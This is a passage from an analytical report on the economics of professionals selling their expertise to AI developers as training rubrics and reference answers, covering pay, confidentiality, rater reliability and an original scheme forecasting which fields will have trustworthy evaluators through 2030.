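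A firm could also plant errors in a copy of a real ledger to estimate how many genuine ones its auditors miss. If they find $s$ of the $S$ planted errors and $n$ genuine ones, the estimated number of genuine errors is

$$\hat{N} = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

If auditors find 15 of the 20 errors planted in a ledger and 6 genuine ones, the ledger probably contained about 8 genuine errors, and they missed about 2. This assumes that they are as likely to find a genuine error as a planted one. If they are only half as likely, the ledger contained about 16 genuine errors and they missed about 10. Fraud is likely to be harder to find than a planted error, because the people committing it adapt to what they expect auditors to check.

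Errors are also difficult to seed in estimates. A false invoice is wrong, but if one bank expects to lose 2% of its loans and a similar bank expects 3%, both may be reasonable. Actual losses become known years later and depend partly on the economy. To test an AI system on loan losses, an area where inspectors had often criticised KPMG, a developer would want to know how experienced auditors judged many banks' estimates, and most of those judgments are in the working papers.

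## Whether practitioners will withhold or sell their knowledge

An auditor can't give a bank's working papers to an AI developer, but she can explain how she judges a loan-loss estimate, and developers pay for such explanations. Selling them might harm her profession, but she weighs the fee against only her own share of that harm, which is usually tiny.

### One lawyer's reasons to sell

The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. Suppose that teaching an AI system to review contracts costs them $1 billion in future income, spread evenly, or about $769 each. A lawyer who spends two hours supplying the review criteria earns $800 at $400 an hour, a rate that recruiters advertised in late 2026. She gains $31 after subtracting her share of the loss, and the other lawyers lose the rest of the $1 billion.

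Even this overstates her loss, because a colleague may sell the same knowledge if she doesn't. Let $L$ be the total loss, $N$ the number of practitioners who share it, and $q$ the probability that somebody else would sell. If she also risks a penalty $S$ with probability $d$, she gains from selling whenever her payment $P$ satisfies

$$P > (1-q)\,\frac{L}{N} + d\,S$$

If a lawyer is 90% sure that someone else would sell the same knowledge, and nobody penalises her, selling it costs her about $77, or less than 12 minutes' pay. Fifty hours of this work would earn her $20,000. Even if no colleague would sell in her place, a bar association that caught one seller in 20 would need a penalty of about $385,000 to deter her, so in practice it would have to threaten her licence.

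Small specialties are better able to withhold their knowledge. If 200 lawyers draft a rare kind of contract and would together lose $20 million if one of them sold, each would lose an average of $100,000, which would take 250 hours to earn back at $400 an hour. They are also more likely to know each other and to notice who sold. But if each is 90% sure that one of the others will sell anyway, the expected loss from selling drops to $10,000, or 25 hours' pay.

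The model counts the whole fee as gain, which is correct only for a lawyer who would otherwise have earned nothing in those hours. A lawyer who can bill clients $400 an hour has little reason to sell. So the sellers will tend to be people with time to spare, which affects how good their judgments are.

InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* similarly argues that a financial adviser who sells detailed knowledge cheaply weakens the bargaining position of every adviser who does similar work. It recommends that advisers think carefully about what to hand over and push for direct payment, not that they refuse to sell.

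### What developers buy

For a 2026 feature in *The Verge*, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. He explains that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write down what good work requires, because most professional work has no automatic tests like those for computer code.

Many of these professionals work through Mercor, a San Francisco company that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match foreign engineers with technology firms. So many AI developers asked it for experts that it changed its business to supply them. Its contractors write rubrics, grade answers against them and write ideal answers, called golden outputs. Some also write out their reasoning step by step, in the style of a chatbot's chain of thought. Others look for questions the current model can't answer correctly, because a developer may want rubrics only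 for tasks the model can't yet do.

A listing for employment lawyers on the job site hackajob combines several of these tasks. The lawyer creates workplace scenarios based on her own practice, such as a harassment investigation or a severance agreement, writes reference answers, and grades AI answers against rubrics. She also attends calibration sessions with others in her specialty. This work gives developers almost exactly the verdicts and criteria that a profession would have to withhold to stop them from training a legal AI system.

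The highest rates get most of the attention, but ordinary rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) has a higher figure in its title. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the platforms' public listings, showed median advertised rates on December 4, 2026 of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for law, medicine and finance work open to American residents. At $24, the lawyer in the example would need about 32 hours to earn back her $769.

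| Source of the figure | Scale of the work |
|---|---|
| Mercor, as Dzieza reports | About 30,000 professionals a week |
| Scale AI, as Dzieza reports | More than 700,000 people with degrees on its books |
| OpenAI document, as 404 Media reports | More than 10,000 contractors on its projects |
| Prolific, as PYMNTS reports | Experts are 30% of participants |

These counts don't measure the same thing, and platforms have reason to quote the largest number. Payments are better evidence of how much work people do. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report from spring 2026 that Mercor was paying contractors more than $2 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $470 each per week, or little more than an hour's work at $400 an hour. Most contributors must work few hours or earn much less than the headline rates.

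A former journalist whom Dzieza interviewed and calls Katya had a job interview with an AI system named Melvin before she met any human manager. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. On her first project, several hundred people spent hours on each task, writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and other workers then reviewed the results. Managers cancelled the project within days. A later project was nearly identical, but it paid $8 an hour less and required her to defeat the model in the same amount of time.

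Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza spoke to said projects became more demanding and worse paid as they went on. If practitioners were successfully withholding scarce knowledge, pay for it would probably rise. But many of his interviewees came from writing and film, where work had already become hard to find. The rates for civil rights attorneys suggest that lawyers can still bargain for more.

### Refusing as a group

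In the 1970s, groups of dentists in Indiana tried the kind of organised withholding that the argument about professional control predicts. Insurers wanted X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary, and the dentists agreed among themselves not to send them. One group, the Indiana Federation of Dentists, had fewer than 100 members, but they were concentrated around three cities, where insurers couldn't easily go elsewhere. The dentists argued that X-rays alone were a poor basis for judging treatment and that insurers might refuse care patients needed. In 1986 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agreement broke antitrust law.

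An American bar association that organised a boycott of AI developers would run a similar risk. A state supreme court, which regulates lawyers in its own right, could forbid them to sell criteria at much less risk, because antitrust law largely exempts a state's own decisions. But the court would still have to catch lawyers who broke the rule. Mercor's contractors work under code names for unnamed clients, and their contracts forbid them to describe the work except in general terms. This secrecy protects the laboratories, but it also makes it hard for lawyers to identify a colleague who is selling criteria.

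A profession's hostility to AI may do little to stop individual members from selling their knowledge. Screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use by studios. But Dzieza spoke to one screenwriter, a single mother who needed the money, who found Mercor through a recruiting link that another writer had posted in a Facebook group for members of their union.

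When people doing this work have organised, they have mostly sought better terms. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that contractors who rated answers for Google through the company GlobalLogic joined forces with the Alphabet Workers Union over pay and working conditions. They weren't trying to keep their knowledge from Google.

The closest thing to an organised refusal came from flight attendants. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how Spirit Airlines, which collapsed in 2026, sold Google its employee records, tax forms, Microsoft Teams messages and millions of emails for $10 million. The Association of Flight Attendants objected in order to defend its members' privacy rather than a professional standard. A judge approved the sale in November, after Google agreed with the union to anonymise the data. A bill in Washington state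 would forbid employers to sell such records even with names removed.

None of this reporting mentions an organised effort by a bar association, medical society or accounting institute to withhold knowledge from AI developers. Such efforts could have gone unreported, because the journalists were mostly investigating platforms and working conditions, and a professional body could discourage its members quietly. But developers have found enough willing lawyers, doctors and finance professionals to build benchmarks such as *PRBench*, so any discouragement has not been very effective.

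Professionals may also give their knowledge away without selling it. Ganuthula and Balaraman describe a paradox in which experts who correct AI tools make them more useful but also speed up the automation of their own expertise. They suggest that this happens as a by-product of ordinary work, often unintentionally. If so, a profession would have to give up the tools as well as the consulting fees to withhold its knowledge effectively. Their paper is a perspective article and doesn't measure how much expertise passes to AI systems in this way. Whether it does depends largely on the contract, since business versions of AI products often come with a promise not to train on customers' data. Under such a promise, a lawyer's corrections would help her finish a document but would not train the developer's models.

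### What money doesn't buy

A lawyer can sell her criteria for judging legal work but not her clients' files, because she owes her clients a duty of confidentiality. Mercor excludes such material from at least some of its work. Its recruitment listing *US & UK-Based Labor & Employment Lawyers* states that applicants won't need "access to confidential or proprietary information from any employer, client, or institution".

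Employers' methods are harder to separate from what their staff know. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (Zeff, 2025), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes laboratories hiring former senior employees of investment banks, consultancies and law firms instead of signing expensive data contracts with those employers. Mercor holds that professional know-how belongs to the individual. This claim is reasonable for a banker's general understanding of how to value a company, but not for the spreadsheet her old bank built to do it. A checklist she reconstructs from memory falls between the two.

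Employers can act against leaks through confidentiality agreements, rules on outside work and trade-secret law, none of which has to mention AI. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are suing competitors and former employees, but it concerns the market for AI engineers. Reports on the market for AI training work don't describe any law firm, hospital or audit firm with a rule specifically about such work. Even without one, an associate whose contract requires permission for outside work would need permission to take a side job training AI.

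OpenAI and the recruiter Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, together with the request that prompted it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relies on a report in *Wired*. OpenAI supplied a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove private or proprietary details.

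This leaves the contractor to decide what is confidential. A marketing manager might safely remove a customer's name from a presentation, but a lawyer usually can't disclose a merger agreement without the client's consent, even if she thinks she has disguised it. A cautious lawyer will upload nothing, or only routine documents. The developer would then learn least about the difficult and unusual work it most needs help with.

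Invented files are a safer substitute. In what Mercor calls world-building, lawyers, consultants, bankers or other professionals act out the work of a team in their field, with their own email accounts, calendars and chat. Dzieza gives the example of a fictional mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team produces a hundred or more documents, and a second team uses them to set tasks that an AI model fails and to write the rubrics and ideal answers. Some workers spent 16 hours a day on the documents.

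| What the developer wants | What it can buy instead | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Client files | Files for a fictional company | A real client and a real outcome |
| A firm's checklist | What former employees remember | Anything they forgot or never understood |
| Past work and its review | Work samples and the original request | Usually the reviewer's comments and the later result |
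| Peer reviews of failed cases | Experts' verdicts on new cases | Evidence of what went wrong in the old ones |

A fictional company has no fraud hidden by its managers unless somebody on the team invented it, and nobody will find out in three years whether the mining company's data centres made money. World-building can therefore test whether a model works the way professionals think it should, but not whether the professionals' advice would have been right.

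### Whether the people paid to judge can be trusted

Selling affects which experts a developer gets, though it doesn't make their judgment unreliable. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some are still in practice, such as a children's hospital doctor in San Francisco who spends ten hours a week training AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

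Inexperience is more of a concern than unemployment, which is poor evidence of incompetence, particularly after a wave of layoffs. The hackajob listing asks for lawyers with one to four years' experience, whereas the professionals who contributed to OpenAI's *GDPval* averaged 14 years. A lawyer in her second year probably knows that a liability cap needs a fraud exception, but she is much less likely to have seen a client lose money because the cap was too low.

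According to Mercor's listing for employment lawyers, applicants need a US qualification and are vetted through a check of their résumé and work history, followed by a short interview. A developer can confirm a lawyer's licence in a public register, which establishes who she is and whether she may practise, but not whether she is good at the work she will be judging.

Pay can also give competent people a reason to judge badly. A contractor who has to make the model fail benefits from including a criterion that most lawyers would consider optional, because the model is more likely to miss it. Tight deadlines add to the pressure. One retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Workers can also lose pay for time that monitoring software classes as unproductive, and some turn the software off and work unpaid to seem faster. The developer's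 records then understate how long careful judgment takes.

Raters can also sabotage the work deliberately. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose answers at random or picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, and was probably right. If honest raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and 5% of raters reverse their choices, the overall rate falls only to 77%.

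One saboteur can do much more harm in a small specialty than in a large one. If three honest experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right in about 90% of cases. If one of them always reports the opposite of their own verdict, the figure drops to about 70%. A hostile seller could therefore do the most damage in the specialties that could most easily withhold their knowledge.

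Covert use of AI seems to be a much more common problem than sabotage. One of Cox's sources, who worked on OpenAI projects, said that contractors were using AI "all the time" and losing their jobs for it. Mercor told him that its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The retail expert in Dzieza's feature asked two chatbots how to change a question so that they couldn't answer it, then asked another whether the result sounded AI-written.

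A developer who pays a lawyer's rate for a rubric written by a chatbot may get little that its own model couldn't have produced. The rubric may also omit many criteria that a person would have included, as model-written rubrics did in the *RubricBench* tests. Using such rubrics in a test would be worse than using them for training, because a model could score well while missing the same things the chatbot missed.

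Reviewers on the OpenAI projects have to spot AI-written work by eye. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and tell them to look for an overall pattern of signs such as repetitive words, odd punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers also may not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their use of AI. Reviewers who rely on these signs will miss a contractor who edits AI text carefully, and may suspect an honest one who writes quickly and uses many dashes.

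Comparing contractors' answers can make the problem worse. If two lawyers secretly give the same contract to the same chatbot, their verdicts will probably agree, and a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will trust them more than two lawyers who read the contract themselves and disagreed. A better check is to include clauses with faults the developer already knows about, but these must be faults that chatbots tend to miss, and finding them requires at least a few lawyers who do the reading themselves.

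## Predicting which fields will lack trustworthy evaluators

A developer can hire lawyers to grade liability clauses and still not know whether to trust their grades. How trustworthy the grades are depends partly on the lawyers and partly on their field. The disputes over surgery, law and auditing suggest five features of a field that make trustworthy evaluators easier to find. The scoring scheme in the table is original to this report and based on those disputes, and nobody has tested it independently.

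| Indicator | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Outsiders can check the results of little of the work | They can check much of it, but slowly or incompletely | They can check most of it within a year, though they may have to average or adjust the results |
| Outside judge | Only the profession judges the work | A rival or regulator may judge it but sees little of the evidence | A rival or regulator may judge it and can get the evidence |
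| Criteria | Mostly unwritten or secret | Published, but hard decisions depend on judgment | Published rules settle most decisions, and developers may use them |
| Disclosure | Practitioners risk their job or licence if they explain how they judge | They may explain their criteria but not hand over cases | They may do both |
| Feedback | Practitioners learn little from results | They learn from results in part of their work | Clear results reach them quickly in most of their work |

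A calculation that anyone can repeat counts as a result. The five scores add up to a total between 0 and 10. If the total is 7 or more, the forecast is that developers will find trustworthy evaluators for most of the field's work. If it is 4 to 6, the forecast is that they will find them for part of the work, and if it is 3 or less, that the field will lack them.

A simple total, like a weighted rubric, lets a field make up for a missing essential with points elsewhere. The scheme therefore makes one exception and puts any field that scores 0 on both outcome and feedback in the lowest group, whatever its total. If nobody ever finds out which work was good, a public rulebook and a strict regulator can't show that any evaluator is competent.

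The scheme also gives credit for an outside judge, such as an insurer, without checking that judge's motives.

### Which experts develop real skill

The feedback indicator comes from research on when experience makes people better at their work. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that psychologists disagreed about how competent experts are because they had studied experts who did different kinds of tasks. Psychologists who studied decisions had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked mainly at experts on stable problems, such as physicists.

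*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. What the expert can observe must be reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn the connection. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgment and Klein for admiring studies of firefighters, and they agreed on these conditions despite expecting to disagree.

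Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and produced a training programme. Good feedback can therefore help with criteria too, because it produces tacit knowledge worth writing down.

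Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau classified accountants, insurance analysts and people who interpret aerial and other photographs as performing well, and court judges, psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers as performing poorly. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. For example, an auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Shanteau gave this example in a personal message, so it is weaker evidence than a published experiment. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, similarly noted that studies of whether experience improves auditors' judgment had produced mixed results, and suggested that the effect of experience depends on knowledge of the particular task. The scheme therefore scores kinds of work instead of whole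 professions.

The poor result for judges matters because a court's decision often serves as the ground truth for a lawyer's work. A judge learns when a higher court reverses her, but may never learn whether a witness she believed was lying. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reports that judges rely heavily on intuition and that the demographic characteristics of judges and litigants affect decisions. Still, "judges" is probably too broad a category. Shanteau and Len Dalgleish later argued in *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) that researchers should assess experts on specific tasks.

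People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them. An evaluator who looked only at how often his predictions came true would have rated him highly.

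Psychotherapists have had feedback without getting better. Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, followed 170 therapists and 6,591 clients at an American university's counselling centre. Clients filled in a progress questionnaire before each session, and the therapists could see the scores. According to *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, the therapists became slightly less effective over time. FORRT, which records replications, lists a 2022 study that found largely no link between experience and results.

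Patients may still benefit from therapy. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, patients improved considerably, but the therapist's experience had no significant effect on how much they improved. The study rated only 29 therapists, so it could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

The harder problem for a developer is choosing which therapists to believe. *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, 2015) discusses Shanteau and David Weiss's distinction between coherence, which is agreement with a field's theory and usual practice, and correspondence, which is agreement with what happens. An astrologer can follow all the rules of astrology and still predict nothing. Shanteau and Weiss thought coherence might be a suitable standard for psychotherapy. Tracey and colleagues strongly disagreed, because experts' ratings of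 a therapist's competence generally don't predict whether clients get better, though there is some evidence that they do for depression. An AI system trained on such ratings might learn to sound like a respected therapist without getting better at helping clients.

### Eight past disputes

The table applies the scheme to disputes whose results are known. The scores are in the order outcome, outside judge, criteria, disclosure and feedback.

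| Dispute | Scores | Forecast of trustworthy evaluators | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery in Codman's Boston, 1914 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 1 = 3 | Lacking | Fits: the public got no comparison of surgeons |
| Bypass surgery in New York, 1991 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 = 8 | For most work | Fits: the public got death rates, though surgeons avoided some sick patients |
| Counselling by clergy, 19th century | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 = 2 | Lacking | Fits: churches judged it by their own teaching |
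| Psychotherapy, 1950 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 = 3 | Lacking | Too low: independent trials later measured its average effect |
| Property papers in Arizona, after 1962 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 = 8 | For most work | Fits: a comparison of states found no extra harm from lay providers |
| Tax work, after 1965 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 = 9 | For most work | Fits: the tax authority judged lawyers' and accountants' work alike |
| Company audits, before 2002 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 = 4 | For part of it | Unclear: peer reviews were informative, but Arthur Andersen passed one just before its collapse |
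| Legal aid in England and Wales, 2003 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 = 6 | For part of it | Too low: reviewers with the files compared lawyers and nonlawyers successfully |

The scheme correctly predicts five of the eight disputes. Choosing one of the three forecasts at random for each dispute would do at least as well about 9% of the time. But the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the same disputes inspired the indicators and the scorer knew how each one had ended.

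The scores are also easy to adjust. Before 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission could act against bad auditors, so audits get 1 point for having an outside judge. Someone who thought the commission was too distant to count would give them 0, which would change the forecast from "for part of it" to "lacking". Changing a single score by one point would change the forecast in four of the eight disputes.

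The choice of disputes could also be misleading, because historians can study only disputes that left records. The table would therefore omit any profession that kept its criteria secret so well that nobody challenged it, even though this is exactly the kind of profession the forecast is about.

The scheme's two clearly wrong predictions were both too pessimistic. In psychotherapy and English legal aid, outsiders had the money or the curiosity to collect evidence that the profession hadn't supplied. AI developers have a lot of money, so the scheme may underestimate them too. A fairer test would have several people score fields that weren't used to design the scheme, such as dentistry or architecture, before anyone looked up how outsiders judge them.

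### Whether verifiability is enough

Many AI researchers have a simpler theory that leaves professions out. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, and a developer can check many answers at once, within seconds and with little error, and rank them. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn. He adds, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that the system must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward.

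Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, scored nearly 18,000 tasks from 894 American occupations on a similar basis. A language model rated each task from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can verify the result, simulate the work and give feedback. If $\bar S$ is a task's average rating, its score is

$$\frac{\bar S - 1}{9} \times 100$$

Tasks that need a human body score zero. Tax preparers scored 70.85, the seventh-highest of all occupations, as one would expect. But mental health counsellors and family therapists scored 5 to 7 points above the median, even though Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of contested judgment.

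This is partly because about 44% of the tasks scored zero for being physical, which makes a desk job look trainable by comparison. Verification is also only one of the eight features, so a high score doesn't mean anyone can tell good work from bad. A task rated 1 for verification and 8 for everything else would average 7.125 and score 68, close to the score for tax preparers. Such tasks are probably rare, since the ratings mostly rise and fall together.

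Verifiability also depends on who has the answers. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check. In professional work, the answers may be in a hospital's peer-review files or an auditor's working papers. Surgical deaths were easy enough to count in Codman's time, so someone judging by verifiability alone would have expected surgery to have good outside evaluators in 1914. But New Yorkers didn't see individual surgeons' death rates until 1991. An AI developer can't wait 77 years for such figures, even though a defender of the theory could point out that they were eventually released.

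Other fields give reason to doubt that professional control explains the lack of trustworthy evaluators. Nobody needs a licence to forecast politics, and analysts publish their reasons every day. Yet the experts in Philip Tetlock's long study, which Kahneman and Klein cite, were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Even if an AI developer hired all of them, none could reliably grade a forecast about 2040 before then. Chief executives' work has a similar problem. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink class it as hard to train AI to do, partly because people disagree about what counts as success.

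The outcome indicator can serve as a rough version of the simpler theory, with 0 meaning that a field lacks evaluators, 1 that it has them for part of the work and 2 that it has them for most of it. On its own, this indicator gets four of the eight historical disputes right. The full scheme gets five, a small improvement for four more indicators. The outcome indicator is wrong about Codman's Boston, Arizona's property papers and English legal aid, but right about psychotherapy, where the full scheme is wrong.

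Research on simple formulas also supports relying on outcomes rather than experts. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. A developer with good outcome records may therefore not need clinicians' criteria. But a formula requires a reliable outcome and many similar cases, and mergers and unusual lawsuits don't provide these.

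More kinds of work are becoming verifiable. *ProfBench* (2025) describes automatic rewards as practical for only a limited set of tasks, but according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, rubrics extend training with such rewards to work that no program can check. Expert-written rubrics already cover enough of medicine, finance and law for *RAR^2* (2026) to train and test models on them. Verifiability in these fields therefore depends partly on practitioners' willingness to help.

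Developers may need less of that help in future. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes a way to turn a small, fixed amount of experts' time into a reward for AI systems in financial services. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), models wrote medical rubrics from reference answers they had also produced. For two of the three models tested, training on these rubrics worked about as well as training on physicians' rubrics. If this holds in other fields, the scheme gives too much weight to published criteria, though it would still matter who can test the finished system.

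### Forecasts to the end of 2030

The table shows scores for eight kinds of work as mainly practised in the United States, with the indicators in the same order as before. Surgery and auditing each appear twice because access to surgical results and the skill of auditors vary so much.

| Work | Scores | Forecast | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax computation | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 = 9 | Developers can check most AI-prepared returns without a panel of accountants | The tax authority corrects returns that passed developers' checks as often as returns that failed |
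| Auditing: matching records | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 = 9 | Tests with planted errors identify the better systems | Systems that do well on planted errors do no better on errors later found in real ledgers |
| Heart surgery with published results | 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 = 8 | Outsiders can tell whether AI advice on operations saves lives | Harmful advice goes unnoticed in the published results for years |
| Surgery with results kept inside the hospital | 2, 0, 1, 1, 2 = 6 | Outsiders can judge AI advice against guidelines but rarely against patients' results | Outsiders test such advice against results as often as they do where results are public |
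| Litigation | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 = 5 | Evaluators are reliable on citations and procedure but not on whether to settle | Litigators who see only the file before trial accurately predict verdicts |
| Psychotherapy | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 = 4 | Trials show whether AI therapy helps on average, but nobody can reliably grade a single session | Experts' ratings of sessions predict which clients improve |
| Auditing: detecting fraud | 0, 2, 1, 1, 0 = 4 | Lacks trustworthy evaluators, by the exception for two zeros | Inspectors' ratings of audits predict which companies later admit fraud |
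| Deal advice | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 = 2 | Lacks trustworthy evaluators | Outside lawyers who grade contracts at signing predict which ones lead to costly disputes |

Experts' judgments count as predictions here only if they do clearly better than a simple formula, such as one based on company size or contract length. Otherwise, a lawyer who gave every long contract a low rating might look skilled only because long contracts tend to cover riskier deals.

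The regulator's access to audit files doesn't change the fraud forecast, because inspectors judge the auditor's evidence. If a fraud never comes to light, neither the auditor nor the inspector learns that the auditor missed it. Planted fraud would provide some feedback, but only on familiar tricks.

Deal lawyers have a similar problem with feedback. A lawyer who accepts a low liability cap rarely learns whether it mattered, because nothing goes wrong or the client settles quietly years later. Larrick and Feiler stress in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience builds expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate. Deal lawyers quickly learn whether the other side will accept a clause, so they may be good at judging what is negotiable but poor at judging what protects the client.

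The forecast for psychotherapy could be too pessimistic, because unreliable experts can sometimes train a judge that is more accurate than they are. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He had an independent diagnosis for each patient. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how they weighed the test results. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because they applied the same weights every time. A reward model might improve on therapists' verdicts in the same way, although it would also copy any mistake the therapists shared. Goldberg needed the independent diagnoses to show that the formulas were more accurate.

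These forecasts are a weak test of whether professional control matters, because the outcome score alone gives the same answer for seven of the eight kinds of work. The exception is surgery whose results stay inside the hospital. The operation is as verifiable there as in New York, so the outcome score alone predicts that outsiders will be equally able to judge AI advice about it, while the full scheme predicts that they will be less able. Developers might prove the full scheme's prediction wrong by buying enough patient charts to do their own follow-up, and researchers could check it by comparing how often anyone tests the same kind of system in each setting.

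The forecast about deal advice could be tested before 2030 with old contracts that American companies had to file publicly, some of which later led to lawsuits. Researchers could give lawyers a mix of contracts that did and didn't end in court, matched by size, type and year, and ask which were badly drafted. They would have to hide the companies' names in case the lawyers remembered the case. The test would miss disputes settled privately, so the results would apply only to contracts whose problems became public.
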